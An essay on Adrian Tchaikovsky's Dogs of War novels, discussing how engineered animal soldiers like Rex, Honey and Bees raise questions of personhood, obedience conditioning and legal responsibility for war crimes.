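# Adrian Tchaikovsky's Dogs of War and Bear Head: engineered minds, personhood and accountability

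## What happens in the two novels, and what kinds of made mind do they contain?

*Dogs of War* (2017) and *Bear Head* (2021) are science fiction novels by the British writer Adrian Tchaikovsky about animals that companies have engineered into soldiers and workers. The animals can think and talk, and much of the conflict in both books comes from people who find their intelligence and speech inconvenient. Tchaikovsky studied zoology and psychology at Reading and then practised law in Leeds. His novel *Children of Time*, about a civilisation of evolved spiders, won the Arthur C. Clarke Award.

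In *Bee Speaker* (2025), which completed the series, a crew from Mars answers a call for help from an Earth whose civilisation has collapsed. The *Dogs of War Series* page on Adrian Tchaikovsky's website lists one prize shortlisting for each novel: *Dogs of War* for the French Prix Utopiales in 2020, *Bear Head* for the Kitschies in 2022, and *Bee Speaker* for the Speakies, a British audiobook award, in 2025. Head of Zeus, the original publisher, reissued *Dogs of War* in January 2026, according to its listing on NetGalley, a site that gives reviewers advance copies.

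In the novels, a "bioform" is an animal, and later also a human, with implants, altered genes and usually human-like intelligence. Armies in this future tried robots first. The Cambridge Geek (*Dogs of War*, 2018) attributes the failure of the AI-controlled armies to hacking, while Chris (*Dogs of War*) writes that the robots' own code went rogue. Either way, the arms makers needed something else to sell, and they turned to animals.

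### The war in Campeche and what follows

*Dogs of War* opens in Campeche, in south-eastern Mexico, where a private security firm called Redmark is fighting a dirty war. According to Publishers Weekly's *Dogs of War* (2022), its contract is to put down anarchist terrorists. Redmark has sent in a Multiform pack, an experimental squad of four bioforms: Rex, a dog, who leads it; Honey, a bear; Dragon, a reptile; and Bees, a swarm. The pack answers to a man named Murray, whom Rex calls Master, and kills the people Murray calls enemies. The dead include men, women and children, according to the review in Strange Horizons, and Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin (2024), in *Re-evaluating the agency of non-human subjects*, put their number in the thousands.

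According to the fullest outline, by a reader in NetGalley's *Member Reviews*, Murray has illegally used chemical weapons and sends the pack to cover up the evidence. The pack then loses contact with him, and for the first time Rex has to work out on his own who the enemy is. He and the others defend a village against the company's own soldiers. Murray is targeting the village to conceal an earlier chemical attack.

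The story gets out, and the novel moves from war to the courtroom. Murray goes on trial as a war criminal, though one NetGalley reader remembers "dodgy commanders getting off the hook". An international court has to decide whether Rex is a dangerous weapon or a living being with a right to life. While Rex is held in locked barracks, a lawyer named Keram John Aslan visits him and takes up his cause. The bioforms survive and gain a new legal status.

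Rex spends his later years as a spokesman and leader for bioforms, a job he never wanted, while Murray still tries to regain control of him. Most reviewers stop there to avoid spoiling the ending, but sauvageloup's *Dogs of War by Adrian Tchaikovsky* reveals that Murray, who had seemed to be dead, is alive, and that Rex dies. Murray does not get away with it this time. According to Familiar Diversions' *Dogs of War (book) by Adrian Tchaikovsky* (2025), he gets what he deserves, and rather more of it than the reviewer expected.

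Several readers think the book should have stopped sooner. A reader on Hardcover calls the last episode pointless and remembers its villain as a man "not unlike Rex's master" who is controlled by something else, which does not quite match sauvageloup's account. One of the NetGalley readers also wanted an earlier ending. They may well be right about the pace, but ending in court would leave out the years in which Rex has to live with his freedom, and he would never face Murray again.

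### Bear Head

*Bear Head* begins a few decades later on Mars, where humans with bodies adapted to the planet work beside bioforms to build Hell City, a place of luxury for the rich. Jimmy Marten, one of the builders, pays for an expensive drug habit by renting his headspace, the data store in his skull, to smugglers. One day the cargo starts talking to him and claims to be Honey, the bear from the first novel, by now a well-known academic and activist. She wants to contact a mind in the Martian desert, which turns out to be Bees. On Earth a populist politician, Warner S. Thompson, is campaigning for Collaring, a programme of controls that would make bioforms unable to refuse an order. Jimmy, Honey and a political secretary share the narration. The bioforms are losing the rights they won in Rex's time, and as *Books : reviews* points out, some have given them up deliberately. Tchaikovsky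 told Nield (2022), in *Talking Dogs*, that about two thirds of the book came to him in a dream.

### Rex, Honey, Dragon and Bees

Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin collect the details of Rex's body from the novel. He stands almost seven feet eight inches tall and can walk on two legs to free his human-shaped hands. He has impact-resistant fibres in his skin and hollow bones as strong as titanium. He can bench-press more than a ton, and he controls his muscles as precisely as a surgeon. Two heavy guns called Big Dogs are mounted on his shoulders and fire at his command. He can smell explosives, drugs, some diseases, and whether a person is lying to him. His voice is also a weapon, with very low frequencies that frighten people. The reviewer at Familiar Diversions fell for Rex when he asked a man named Hartnell whether he could have a nice voice instead.

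Rex likes people, and still likes them after he learns what they have done with him. Tchaikovsky drew on his reading about dog cognition to explain this to Nield. He said dogs have evolved over fifteen thousand years to fit an environment made up of humans, so he found it hard to imagine a dog that cut itself off from them completely.

Honey is bigger than Rex and much cleverer. Sitting down, she is taller than a standing man. She carries the heavy weapons, but she is the first to stop using them when the pack meets a crowd of frightened civilians: "Does that make them enemies just because they are scared?" Strange Horizons mentions that she would like to be a college professor. The Cambridge Geek found her unexpectedly gentle, and the scene with the civilians supports that, but Tchaikovsky described her more coolly, telling Nield that she sees humanity as an environment she has to survive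 in and potentially as a tool. Both descriptions can be true, since someone who studies humans that closely would notice their fear as well as what it makes them do.

Dragon measures twenty feet from his crocodile's snout to the tip of his whip-like tail. His makers drew on anoles and monitor lizards and gave him the swivelling eye of a chameleon. He changes colour to hide, and he works as the squad's sniper. His motives are harder to establish. The Eloquent Page's *Dogs of War by Adrian Tchaikovsky* (2017) describes him as caring only about following orders and doing nothing unless he has to. In an email interview with Simpson, in *Adrian Tchaikovsky*, Tchaikovsky described him as lazy, unsentimental and "profoundly resentful of having to be anyone's plaything". Both descriptions fit a large lizard that lies in the sun until somebody gives him an order, so an observer could not tell from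 his conduct alone whether he was loyal or resentful.

Bees is a swarm of engineered insects that forms a single mind, which Tchaikovsky calls a distributed intelligence. A character who takes her for ordinary bees learns that the right word is "She, singular". Bees scouts for the squad and carries several poisons. Her favourite drives enemies mad so that they fight each other.

### How the engineers made Rex obey

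Murray tells Rex which humans are enemies and which are friends. Rex can't override Murray's orders because of his hierarchy, a built-in ranking of whose orders count. The same ranking puts Rex above the other three. When he carries out an order, his feedback chip rewards him with the feeling of being a Good Dog, which he wants more than anything. Fortune, in *DOGS OF WAR*, describes the reward as going directly into his body. Most accounts mention only the reward, but one NetGalley reader says the chip also punishes, and Rex certainly dreads being a Bad Dog.

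The chip rewards Rex for obeying, whatever the result. He gets the same warm feeling whether the people he has just killed were gunmen or children. He relies on Murray, whom he calls Master, to label people as enemies, and he cannot check the labels. Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin quote a passage in which he tries. Looking at a camp full of tents, he wonders whether finding weapons there would make the people enemies. He thinks there ought to be a link, but then remembers that Master has also declared unarmed humans enemies. Nothing he can see or smell about a person corresponds to the word "enemy", because the word means only that Murray has called them one.

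This way of controlling an animal resembles the psychology that Tchaikovsky was taught as a student and came to dislike. He told Nield that the lectures he attended on animal behaviour followed B. F. Skinner, the American behaviourist who explained conduct through reward and punishment, and treated animals as "biological robots" that neither think nor feel. In the novel, the engineers try to make this theory true by building it into the animals. Chris adds that they had most success with dogs because humans and dogs already share a brain chemistry that makes each other's company rewarding, and the chip reinforces it. But Redmark also wanted soldiers who could handle a battle by themselves, which takes judgement. The Cambridge Geek remarks that the pack turn out "just a little too intelligent" once they begin to discuss whether killing humans is right.

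The sources disagree about who sets Rex free. Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin say that Murray's assistant deactivates the hierarchy. One NetGalley reader credits Honey, and another says only that someone hijacks the programming. Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin's article is the more reliable source because it works closely from the text, although it cites no page for this event. Honey may have contributed to what the assistant did.

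When the hierarchy is switched off, Rex is no longer compelled to obey, but he still wants to. He can now say no to Murray, yet he still judges himself by whether somebody calls him good, and he takes the rest of the book to get over this. Tchaikovsky told Nield that the old values stay with Rex because they are "a part of the way he thinks", even with the hardware gone. Nield compared him to a dog that keeps walking at its owner's side after the lead comes off. Strange Horizons notes that Rex takes little pleasure in thinking for himself. It is hard work and he might get it wrong, so he would prefer that Master or Honey did it for him. For much the same reason, he does not want to lead other bioforms, who could lose their freedom if he chose badly.

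### An honest narrator who does not understand his own story

Rex narrates most of *Dogs of War*, beginning with "My name is Rex. I am a Good Dog." Tchaikovsky told Simpson that Rex differs from an ordinary unreliable narrator because he never lies, but that early on he understands so little of what he reports that readers should look past his judgement to what Redmark is doing. Rex insists, for example, that he is in charge of his squad when he can decide almost nothing. Tchaikovsky described the technique to Nield as leapfrogging over the narrator. Rex describes an action and is pleased with himself, while the reader recognises a war crime. Rex keeps the reader's sympathy while doing terrible things because the reader can also see how much Murray has hidden from him.

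Rex's narration would be tiring for a whole novel, so Tchaikovsky includes chapters from human characters and other bioforms, which supply what Rex could not know. Some sections are headed "[redacted]" and don't identify their narrator at first. Tchaikovsky added most of these late in the writing to connect the parts of the book. Rex's own sentences also change, from flat statements at the start to a wearier, more reflective style.

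Tchaikovsky names H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896) as the "root text" of the novel. In Wells, a scientist on a remote island cuts and reshapes animals into half-human creatures, who live in fear of him under a law they cannot understand. Rex plainly resembles them, and Tchaikovsky acknowledges the debt by naming a company Morrow Incorporated, a pun on Moreau. He also hid an animal in the name of every major human character, such as the moray eel in Murray and the marten in Marten. Unlike Moreau, who works for the sake of research, Murray has found a commercial use for the same idea, as Strange Horizons observes. Tchaikovsky also lets his creature speak for itself, whereas Wells tells the story through Prendick, a human visitor who pities the creatures from outside.

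The other model is Lennie, from John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* (1937), an enormously strong farm labourer who understands very little and kills without meaning to. Tchaikovsky told Nield that he was building on this familiar mixture of threat and innocence, with one difference. Whereas Lennie is simple by nature, Rex is naive only because Murray and his makers have kept him ignorant, and he can in principle overcome this by learning.

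Some readers find Rex's learning unconvincing. A Hardcover reader thinks it unearned and says that Tchaikovsky made him smarter because the plot required it, and a NetGalley reader objects that most of the change happens between the parts of the book. If that is right, readers have to take the author's word for the difference between Rex and Lennie. The passage about the tents is better evidence of Rex's learning than anything in the later chapters. It comes on page 41, long before the trial, and Rex has already caught his master in a contradiction.

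## Is Rex a weapon or a person, and who answers for the killings?

Rex has already killed people by the time he begins to doubt the word "enemy". When news of the massacres gets out of Campeche, Murray stands trial. Rex is closer to an exhibit than a defendant, because the judges have to decide what he is. Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin write that the world holds Rex responsible, which probably describes public opinion in the novel better than it describes the charges.

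Rex's lawyer, Keram John Aslan, works for the court. At their first meeting he finds that his notes don't quite match what Rex tells him, and guesses that a clerk mixed up the records because nobody thought it mattered. Tchaikovsky told Nield that he enjoyed writing a "genuinely principled" lawyer, since lawyers get such terrible press, but even Aslan starts out thinking of his client as a thing. In the passage that Strange Horizons quotes, he looks at Rex's face and wonders how anyone could see "this thing" as anything but a threat. He expects the authorities to exterminate the bioforms, and courts that exist to punish genocide to carry one out.

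The reviewer at Familiar Diversions kept wishing that Aslan had someone on his team who knew how engineers make bioforms, because everybody seemed to be working without that knowledge. The gap matters because whether Rex could have disobeyed depends on what his implants did. Without an engineer to explain them, the judges can go only by how he looks and talks.

Reviewers say the bioforms gain a new legal status from the case, but do not describe the terms of the ruling. Murray's trial achieves less, since he is later free to come after Rex again.

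### Which court, and what could it do?

On page 162 of the novel, Aslan introduces himself as working for the International Criminal Court. The Strange Horizons review and Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin's article both put the case before the International Court of Justice, but the novel is the better authority. The article's sentence about the court is also so close in wording to the review's that the two hardly count as independent sources. Both courts sit in The Hague, and people confuse them often enough that The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law includes a warning about it.

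The International Court of Justice could not try Murray, because under Article 34 of its Statute only states can be parties to its cases. But it can give an advisory opinion on a legal question when the UN General Assembly or another authorised body asks for one, which is the nearest real procedure to asking a court what Rex is.

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It had 125 member states in June 2025, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Mexico joined in 2005, so the court could hear a case about killings in Campeche even if Murray came from a country that never joined.

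Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, limits the court's jurisdiction to "natural persons", meaning human beings as opposed to companies or states. Prosecutors therefore could not charge Redmark, and they could charge Rex only if the judges were willing to call an engineered dog a natural person. If the judges convicted him, the heaviest sentence they could pass would be life imprisonment.

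So Aslan's nightmare would need new law in The Hague, but a national government would not need any, because if Rex is property, his owner can destroy him without asking a judge. For years, the US military killed its working dogs or left them behind when it no longer needed them, until Robby's Law in 2000 allowed people to adopt them.

### The trap in both answers

If Rex is a weapon, he can't be guilty of anything, any more than a rifle can, but his owner may scrap him. Personhood would protect him from that, but a prosecutor may then want to try him for thousands of deaths. Aslan has to win his client a right to life without getting him put on trial.

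Aslan can argue both that Rex is a person and that he is not to blame, but he needs separate reasons for each. The law already protects people whom it does not try. A child has a right to life, but under Article 26 of the Rome Statute the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over anyone who was under eighteen at the time of the crime. Tchaikovsky told Simpson that Rex starts the book in "childlike (if bloody-handed) naivety". On that description, Rex is much more like a child soldier than a rifle or an adult who enlisted.

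Tchaikovsky sees something more cynical going on. He told Nield that once you have assigned a group to a lesser category, you can have it do things you don't want "people" to do. If the result is horrible, you can point to what the group has done and have it destroyed. He said humans have done this to each other throughout history and still do. Murray's side can therefore treat the bioforms as equipment when he sends them into a village and as murderers when somebody finds the bodies.

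### Does Rex have rights?

Aslan argues that anything that thinks and feels like a human deserves "some sort of recognition, some sort of basic rights", and that this includes Rex (p. 168).

Good evidence supports what he says about Rex's mind. Rex has noticed that Master's labels are inconsistent. Later, locked in the barracks, Rex notices that the bioforms frighten the guards most when they talk, and he can't see why, since talking is the human thing to do. He is working out how he looks to somebody else. A sceptic could still answer that Redmark built a machine that produces such remarks, and that nobody is entitled to infer feelings from them.

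Tchaikovsky had met much the same answer in his Skinnerian psychology lectures, where students could describe what an animal did but not say that it felt or thought anything. He called this "a very convenient belief" for people who want to experiment on animals. He also thought it had discouraged research. He said that nobody really studied crabs for a long time because everyone assumed they were little robots, and that their complicated social lives are only now coming to light, though he allowed that he might have missed earlier work. He is a bit unfair to Skinner, who did not deny that feelings exist and treated them as something else to explain. But his point holds against the sceptic in court, whose doubt, applied consistently, would also cover the judges, because behaviour is the only evidence of their feelings too.

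The phrase "like a human" is the weaker part of Aslan's case. Tchaikovsky told Simpson that he worked hard to stop Rex from being "a man in a dog suit". The better he succeeded, the less Aslan's argument covers Rex, and it covers Dragon even less. For similar reasons, Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin, drawing on the theorist Cary Wolfe, reject the habit of seeing animals as deficient humans. Aslan could have argued that anything able to suffer deserves protection, whether or not it resembles us, but he may have judged that frightened people would sooner give rights to something they recognised. Appealing to that resemblance is probably good advocacy, but it sets a poor precedent for bioforms less like humans.

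One of the two versions of the opposing case is Murray's remark that "they're not human; they have no rights" (page 34). This assumes that only humans can have rights, which is the point in dispute. Murray is explaining why animals make good soldiers rather than arguing that they lack rights. Elsewhere in the novel, humans call bioforms "disposable" because it is cheaper to breed new ones (page 64), and count it an advantage that a dead one leaves no "grieving relatives" (page 126). The makers ruined a great many dogs before they got Rex right, which they could not have done with men (page 24). Redmark chose dogs because they had no rights, so their lack of rights is hardly a discovery about them. "Not human" also gets harder to apply once engineers start altering people, as they have by *Bear Head*.

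The argument from danger is better, because it can admit that Rex has a mind. He was built to kill and has killed on a huge scale. He might do it again if somebody regained control of him, which Murray tries to do. The public has a right to be safe from that, so the authorities should destroy him. Nearly all of this is true, but the conclusion does not follow, because engineers could remove his guns and make sure nobody could switch the hierarchy back on. A state would have to try measures like these before it killed a dangerous human, and it certainly could not kill everyone of the same kind.

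The guards' fear of talking bioforms is also awkward for this argument, because speech is the least lethal thing about most of them. Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin explain the fear through Julia Kristeva's idea of abjection, the horror people feel at whatever blurs the boundary between themselves and something else. A simpler explanation is that a weapon that can talk can also plan. The guards may be right to worry about that, but then they are worried that Rex has a mind, which concedes half of Aslan's case.

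### Orders and blame

Whether Rex has a right to life is a separate question from who is responsible for the killings. Rex's defence is that nobody is to blame for an act they could not refuse. The hierarchy left him unable to refuse Murray, so he is not to blame for the killings Murray ordered. Murray could have chosen otherwise and knew what Rex did not, so the fault is his. The reviewer at the blog Superior Realities agrees that the human master bears "the ultimate responsibility".

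Under the Rome Statute, Murray would face criminal liability whatever the judges decided about Rex. Article 25 covers anyone who orders a crime or commits one through another person, even if that person is not criminally responsible. If Rex is only a weapon, the case is simpler, because Murray killed people with it.

Murray could defend himself more easily over killings that he denied ordering. Article 28 makes commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But a weapon doesn't commit crimes, so on this one point Murray would benefit if the judges refused to call Rex a person. He could then say that his equipment had malfunctioned.

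Rex's defence that he was following orders would probably fail. Article 33 allows that defence only if the person was legally obliged to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The rule assumes that a soldier could have refused, even if he would have suffered for it. Rex would have a better defence under Article 31, which excuses a person whose mental disease or defect destroyed the capacity to understand or control what he was doing. Rex's implant is not a disease, and Redmark would be unlikely to call it a defect, but it removed his control just as completely.

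Tchaikovsky asked Nield whether a police dog is a good dog if it has just torn out a protester's throat on its handler's command. He thought the answer between dog and handler is probably yes, unless the humans want to blame the dog, in which case it suddenly becomes a bad dog. The dog has done the same thing either way, so "good" and "bad" reflect what the humans need from it afterwards, and neither word is evidence of guilt. Humans give praise in the same way. *How governments are using science fiction to predict potential threats* (Ryder, 2023) mentions Kuno, a real dog who received the canine equivalent of the Victoria Cross for saving soldiers in Afghanistan, where humans had sent him.

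The police dog example fits Rex well at the start of the book but less well later, because Rex eventually becomes able to ask what the protest was about, which a police dog never could. Tchaikovsky extends the lesson to humans, and told Nield that patriotism, nationalism and religious faith can all work as demands for unquestioning obedience. But a human patriot can usually look into the cause he serves, and is partly at fault if he doesn't. Rex's ignorance excuses him for as long as Murray controls what Rex can find out.

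Honey stops shooting at the frightened civilians, but this is weak evidence that Rex could have stopped in the earlier massacres. According to Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin, the hierarchy is already off when Rex puzzles over the tents, and Honey's scene comes a page later. The scene therefore shows what she does when she has a choice, but very little about whether any of the pack had one before. Honey may be harder to defend than Rex. Tchaikovsky described her to Simpson as "always several steps ahead" of Rex and of the humans. If she understood all along what the pack was doing in Campeche, she can say that she was unable to refuse, but she can't say, as Rex can, that she didn't know.

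Rex's defence of the village, which nobody ordered, is the best evidence that the massacres came from Murray and not from something savage in Rex. It also begins to weaken his excuse, because if he deserves credit for the village, he can deserve blame for what he does next. But he becomes responsible only gradually, which is hard to express in a verdict of guilty or not guilty. He still longs to be a Good Dog, and Tchaikovsky calls loyalty "a very easy lever" for getting people to do bad things. Murray can still exploit that loyalty after the hardware is off.

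### Disposable bodies and cyborgs

Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin argue that the bioforms are "disposable bodies", the philosopher Rosi Braidotti's phrase for those whom Western humanism has ranked below its model human. The novel's human characters use the word "disposable" themselves, which supports this reading. There is less support in the novel for blaming transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology, as Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin do. Redmark has no such hope and wants cheap soldiers whom nobody will mourn, which an arms company could want without holding any philosophy.

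They also read the bioforms as examples of Donna Haraway's cyborg, "a hybrid of machine and organism". Rex fits that definition, but the cyborg appealed to Haraway because it felt no loyalty to the military and capitalism that produced it, and Rex can hardly bear to leave his makers. Dragon, who resents everybody, is closer to what she had in mind. Haraway's later book about dogs and people, *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003), suits Rex much better.

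Their other comparison is with Frankenstein, and they quote Bruno Latour's view that Frankenstein's real crime was abandoning his creature, not making it. This fits the people who want to dispose of the bioforms after the war, but not Murray, who spends much of the book trying to get Rex back, when Rex might have been better off abandoned.

### Is the novel too blunt?

Strange Horizons had no complaints about the book and read it as a long legal argument on behalf of its non-human characters. Other readers consider that a fault. Chris Napier, in Grimdark Magazine in 2020, liked the characters but found the handling of the themes heavy-handed. Brikman (2023), in *'Dogs of War' by Adrian Tchaikovsky*, gave it four out of five and called it "a bit too on the nose". The reviewer at Superior Realities had nearly the opposite complaint, that Tchaikovsky had squeezed a trilogy's worth of story into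 350 pages and so gave too little attention to obedience to orders, AI research and corporate power.

The charge of bluntness is partly fair when it comes to blame. Murray is so vile that few readers will hesitate to convict him. A decent officer who passed on a plausible order would have made a harder case, and a more common one. Tchaikovsky also makes it easier to sympathize with Rex by making him a dog. The reviewer at Familiar Diversions admits to being a softie about animals in books, and was ready to like Rex from the start. Having Dragon narrate would have tested Aslan's argument much harder.

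### Armed robots

Several readers have applied the novel to real AI. Eric Brown, reviewing it for the Guardian in December 2017, called it a timely warning about artificial intelligence and super-weapons in unscrupulous hands. Chris wondered whether the rogue military robots in the backstory allude to today's AI and drones. Ryder's 2023 article discusses the novel under bio-engineering and mentions drones only in relation to Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game*, but he has since written a book, *Science Fiction and the Future of War*. In Lancaster University's announcement of the book, *From Starship Troopers to Warhammer 40k, what can science fiction teach us*, he lists the bioforms alongside remote warfare. He is concerned, among other things, with how new technology changes what counts as a soldier.

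The argument about blame carries over to armed robots more easily than the argument about rights. Aslan's plea depends on Rex's thoughts and feelings, so no one could make the same plea for a drone unless it had them too. But a commander can blame a malfunctioning drone as readily as Murray can blame a dog. Tchaikovsky made the connection himself in 2024, telling the Spanish newspaper El Periódico that the AI-controlled drones and armed robots now in development are meant to protect the people who give the orders, not to save lives in war zones.

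## Can a swarm or a stored copy of a mind be a person?

In arguing for Rex, Aslan assumes a client with one mind in one body, which guards can lock in a barracks and judges can see. Bees has many bodies, and by the time of *Bear Head* Honey has none of her own. Both still talk, plan and remember, so Aslan could say nearly everything about them that he said about Rex, but he would have more trouble explaining to a court exactly who his client was.

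### How Bees is one mind

The insects that make up Bees hatch from pupae whose growth the engineers have accelerated, and each one joins what Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin call an "intricate network of intelligence". No single insect does the thinking. Each is to Bees roughly what a nerve cell is to Rex, except that an insect can fly away from the others and sting.

That is why a character insists on "She, singular". "They" would mean a crowd of small animals, each with its own will, whereas Bees speaks on one channel and holds one opinion at a time. When Nield asked Tchaikovsky whether Bees was a she, he answered that "arguably they are a they, who are also feminine". But that question was about gender, which he said works differently in insects, so the character's correction is better evidence of whether Bees is one mind.

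In *Im Krieg*, the German edition of *Dogs of War* (Tchaikovsky, 2019), Bees reports her "integrity" as a percentage during the opening massacre. It falls from 99 per cent to 81, then 74, then 67. Her insects don't die when they sting, but they run out of venom, and she withdraws the empty ones. At 67 per cent she asks for replacements and wants the new bodies to hatch faster.

By her own measure, a third of Bees is now out of action. Yet she is as articulate as she was at the start, and a moment later she agrees with Honey about why Murray wants no survivors. So losing insects seems to reduce her reach and firepower well before it affects her intelligence. If the losses went on, she would eventually have too few insects to think at all, but it would be hard to say at what percentage she had died.

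Her request for new bodies reads more like an order for supplies than a plea for her life. Tchaikovsky may have meant it that way. In Nautilus' *What We Misunderstand About Robots*, he argued that a mind can be intelligent without caring whether it survives. He said animals want to live because those that survived were more likely to leave offspring, while an artificial mind would want to live only if somebody had told it to. Bees doesn't fit this theory neatly, because her makers started from insects, which did evolve, and had good reason to want a swarm that kept itself in repair. Whatever the cause, she does act to save herself later.

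### How a scout became an outlaw

In Çınar Yastıbaş and Tekin's summary, Murray explains that she may not be much good at abstract thought or strategy but is unmatched in combat and reconnaissance. By the time of *Bear Head*, according to Track of Words, she has "laid the foundations of human life on Mars", which must have taken a good deal of strategy.

Either she has grown or Murray was wrong about her, and probably both. Unlike a dog, a swarm can add bodies, and it may become more intelligent as it does. An officer who uses a swarm only for fighting also won't learn what else it can do.

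On Earth, the World Senate labels her a terrorist. SFFWorld's *Bear Head by Adrian Tchaikovsky* adds that somebody tried to kill her with a virus, that hoped-for peace talks failed, and that she and an ally called HumOS had to go underground. SFFWorld doesn't mention any attack by her. Track of Words calls her "something of a digital bogeyman" by this stage, while the builders of Hell City rely on her work.

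*Im Krieg* gives the history behind this fear. The robot armies failed in Kashmir, where machines hacked other machines until only faulty code remained and nobody controlled any of them. Some of those robots are still active, running on sunlight and killing whatever moves. Anyone who had seen the footage would be nervous about a mind that is itself a network, even if it had done nothing wrong.

An infection also makes sense as a weapon against Bees, because whatever connects her bodies could carry it from one to the next. Soldiers couldn't shoot every insect in the swarm, and police couldn't arrest it.

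### Punishing or killing a swarm

Suppose the World Senate had put Bees on trial instead. If the judges convicted her, the guards would have to decide how much of her to lock up. A dozen bees in a jar would not be a person. If the guards caught half the swarm and cut it off from the rest, Bees might become two minds, and so two people, one in prison and one outside, who would both remember the crime.

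Killing Bees is just as hard to define. Swatting one insect does her almost no harm, but jamming the signals between the insects could destroy her without hurting any of them. A law that protected her would therefore have to protect the connections more than the insects.

A right to life for Bees would also have to include a right to breed. Her bodies wear out or die, so a ban on hatching new ones would eventually kill her. But a right to hatch as many as she liked would understandably alarm her neighbours. The human right to life doesn't raise this problem, because a human can't stay alive by multiplying. The court that heard Rex's case could grant him roughly what it would grant a man, but it would have to create a new kind of right for Bees.

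### HumOS

HumOS, who goes into hiding with Bees, is a distributed intelligence that uses human bodies. GeekDad (2021) doesn't name her, but its description of "human hive minds that stretch across numerous bodies" fits her. SFFWorld mistakenly calls her a "computer operating system intelligence", perhaps because her name ends in "OS". In *Bear Head by Adrian Tchaikovsky*, strategineer mentions her alongside the distributed intelligences that the world has turned its back on.

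*Dogs of War* hints at HumOS early. The unnamed woman who narrates the second chapter says that she held committee meetings in the back rooms of her mind before flying to Campeche, and that nothing had prepared her for the pack, least of all for Bees. In the next chapter, a visitor called Ellene Asanto lands in Campeche. Strange Horizons describes another character, Maria Hellene, as a "sentient android" who has to pretend to be human. The names Ellene and Hellene are so similar that Tchaikovsky probably intends both women as bodies of HumOS, which would mean that Hellene is neither an android nor a separate person.

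HumOS would confuse a court in a different way from Bees, because each of her bodies is a human being and so would count as a natural person under the Rome Statute. Officials who didn't realise the bodies shared one mind might give her several passports and several votes. She is also easier to wrong than Bees, because a human brain cut off from HumOS might go on thinking by itself, while an insect cut off from Bees is only an insect. Killing one of her bodies could therefore be murder, even if HumOS as a whole survived.

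### Two versions of Bees

Distance eventually splits Bees into two minds, without anyone imprisoning her. Swardstrom (2025), in *Bee Speaker (Dogs of War #3) by Adrian Tchaikovsky*, says that by *Bear Head* she has divided her intelligence between Mars and Earth. *Bee Speaker* is set about two centuries later, and the crew who answer Earth's call for help end up three hundred million kilometres from their home on Mars. A radio signal takes nearly seventeen minutes to cover that distance, so the two halves could exchange messages but could hardly think as one mind, and they were bound to drift apart.

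The Bees on Earth and the Bees on Mars become very different. Jelic, reviewing *Bee Speaker* in *SFRA Review*, describes the Bees on Earth as a tyrant who cares only about her own survival and tries to control everyone. Some of the humans there revere her as a kind of god, according to Swardstrom. The Bees on Mars has helped to build a fairly peaceful society, and by the end the humans on Earth realise they need her guidance. Jelic leaves open whether she will treat them any better than her predecessor did.

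Jelic also says that the Martian Bees has neither empathy nor preferences and is "still not sentient", meaning that she cannot feel. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier books. Bees had a favourite poison in Campeche, which is a preference. Jelic's own review also defines bioforms as sentient beings, and Bees belonged to the first pack of bioforms. Perhaps Jelic means only that the Martian Bees has not yet taken anybody's side.

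The review's distinction between moral status and moral agency, which Jelic thinks students could explore through the novel, is more useful. A being has moral status if others have to take its interests into account, and moral agency if it can be blamed for what it does. Jelic is unsure whether Bees will turn out to be a moral agent, but expects her to decide whether humans should go on enhancing their bodies, and anyone who can make that kind of decision can be blamed for it.

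It would be unfair, though, to hold her responsible for what the tyrant did. Both versions remember Campeche, and if Bees deserved any blame for the killings there, both have inherited it. Each is responsible only for its own actions after they separated, so assigning blame requires knowing when the split happened.

### How Honey gets into Jimmy's head

Honey begins her story in *Bear Head* as an elderly academic on Earth, with a single body that she later loses. Runalong the Shelves' *Bear Head by Adrian Tchaikovsky* says that people often consult her about bioform rights but rarely let her on a panel about her other subjects, although strategineer credits her with more than twelve doctorates. She also has some history with the politician Warner S. Thompson.

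Her mind then becomes data, which strategineer calls a "personality upload", Runalong the Shelves calls an "AI download" and SFcrowsnest's *Bear Head by Adrian Tchaikovsky (book review)* calls a "downloaded personality". "AI" is the most misleading of these terms because it suggests that a programmer wrote her, when everything in the file comes from a bear who grew up and had a career.

The data travels from Earth to Mars and goes into Jimmy's headspace, which he has rented to a gangster called Sugar. *Books : reviews* says that he has "uploaded the wrong data", and it is certainly wrong from his point of view. But Runalong the Shelves writes that Honey "got herself into Jimmy's head", and she arrives wanting to find Bees, so the upload was probably her plan, or at least partly hers.

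If it was, she can't remember it. She knows who she is and whom she is looking for, but she remembers only fragments of her last days on Earth and has to work out from them how she came to be on Mars. Her chapters follow that search. Track of Words notes that the narrators begin at slightly different times and gradually catch up with one another.

Honey can evidently speak through Jimmy, whom SFFWorld describes as "the articulate body through which Honey's ideas are communicated", but she does not simply take him over. The two of them bicker, and Runalong the Shelves stresses that they have to work together, which would hardly be necessary if she could control his movements whenever she liked. GeekDad says that Honey has lost her physical form, so she has no bear body to return to.

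### Is it Honey, a copy or a record?

Unlike a diary, the voice in Jimmy's head can argue with him and change its mind, so it is more than a record of what Honey thought. It is harder to say whether the voice is Honey herself or a very good copy. Philosophers have argued about cases like hers for centuries, and the terms used below are theirs, not the novel's.

On one well-known view, someone remains the same person over time through psychological continuity, an unbroken chain of memories, intentions and character, whatever happens to the body. John Locke imagined a prince's consciousness waking up in a cobbler's body, and held that the person who woke was the prince. By this test the voice is Honey, because she has Honey's character and unfinished business. The gaps in her memory don't count much against her, since a woman who wakes up in hospital with no idea how she got there is still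 the same woman.

The standard objection is that data can be copied twice. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. The process seems less like travel when a newer model of the machine leaves the original alive. If Sugar had sent Honey's file to two couriers, each would carry a copy with an equal claim to be Honey. They couldn't both be her, because then they would be the same person as each other, yet one could be asleep while the other was talking.

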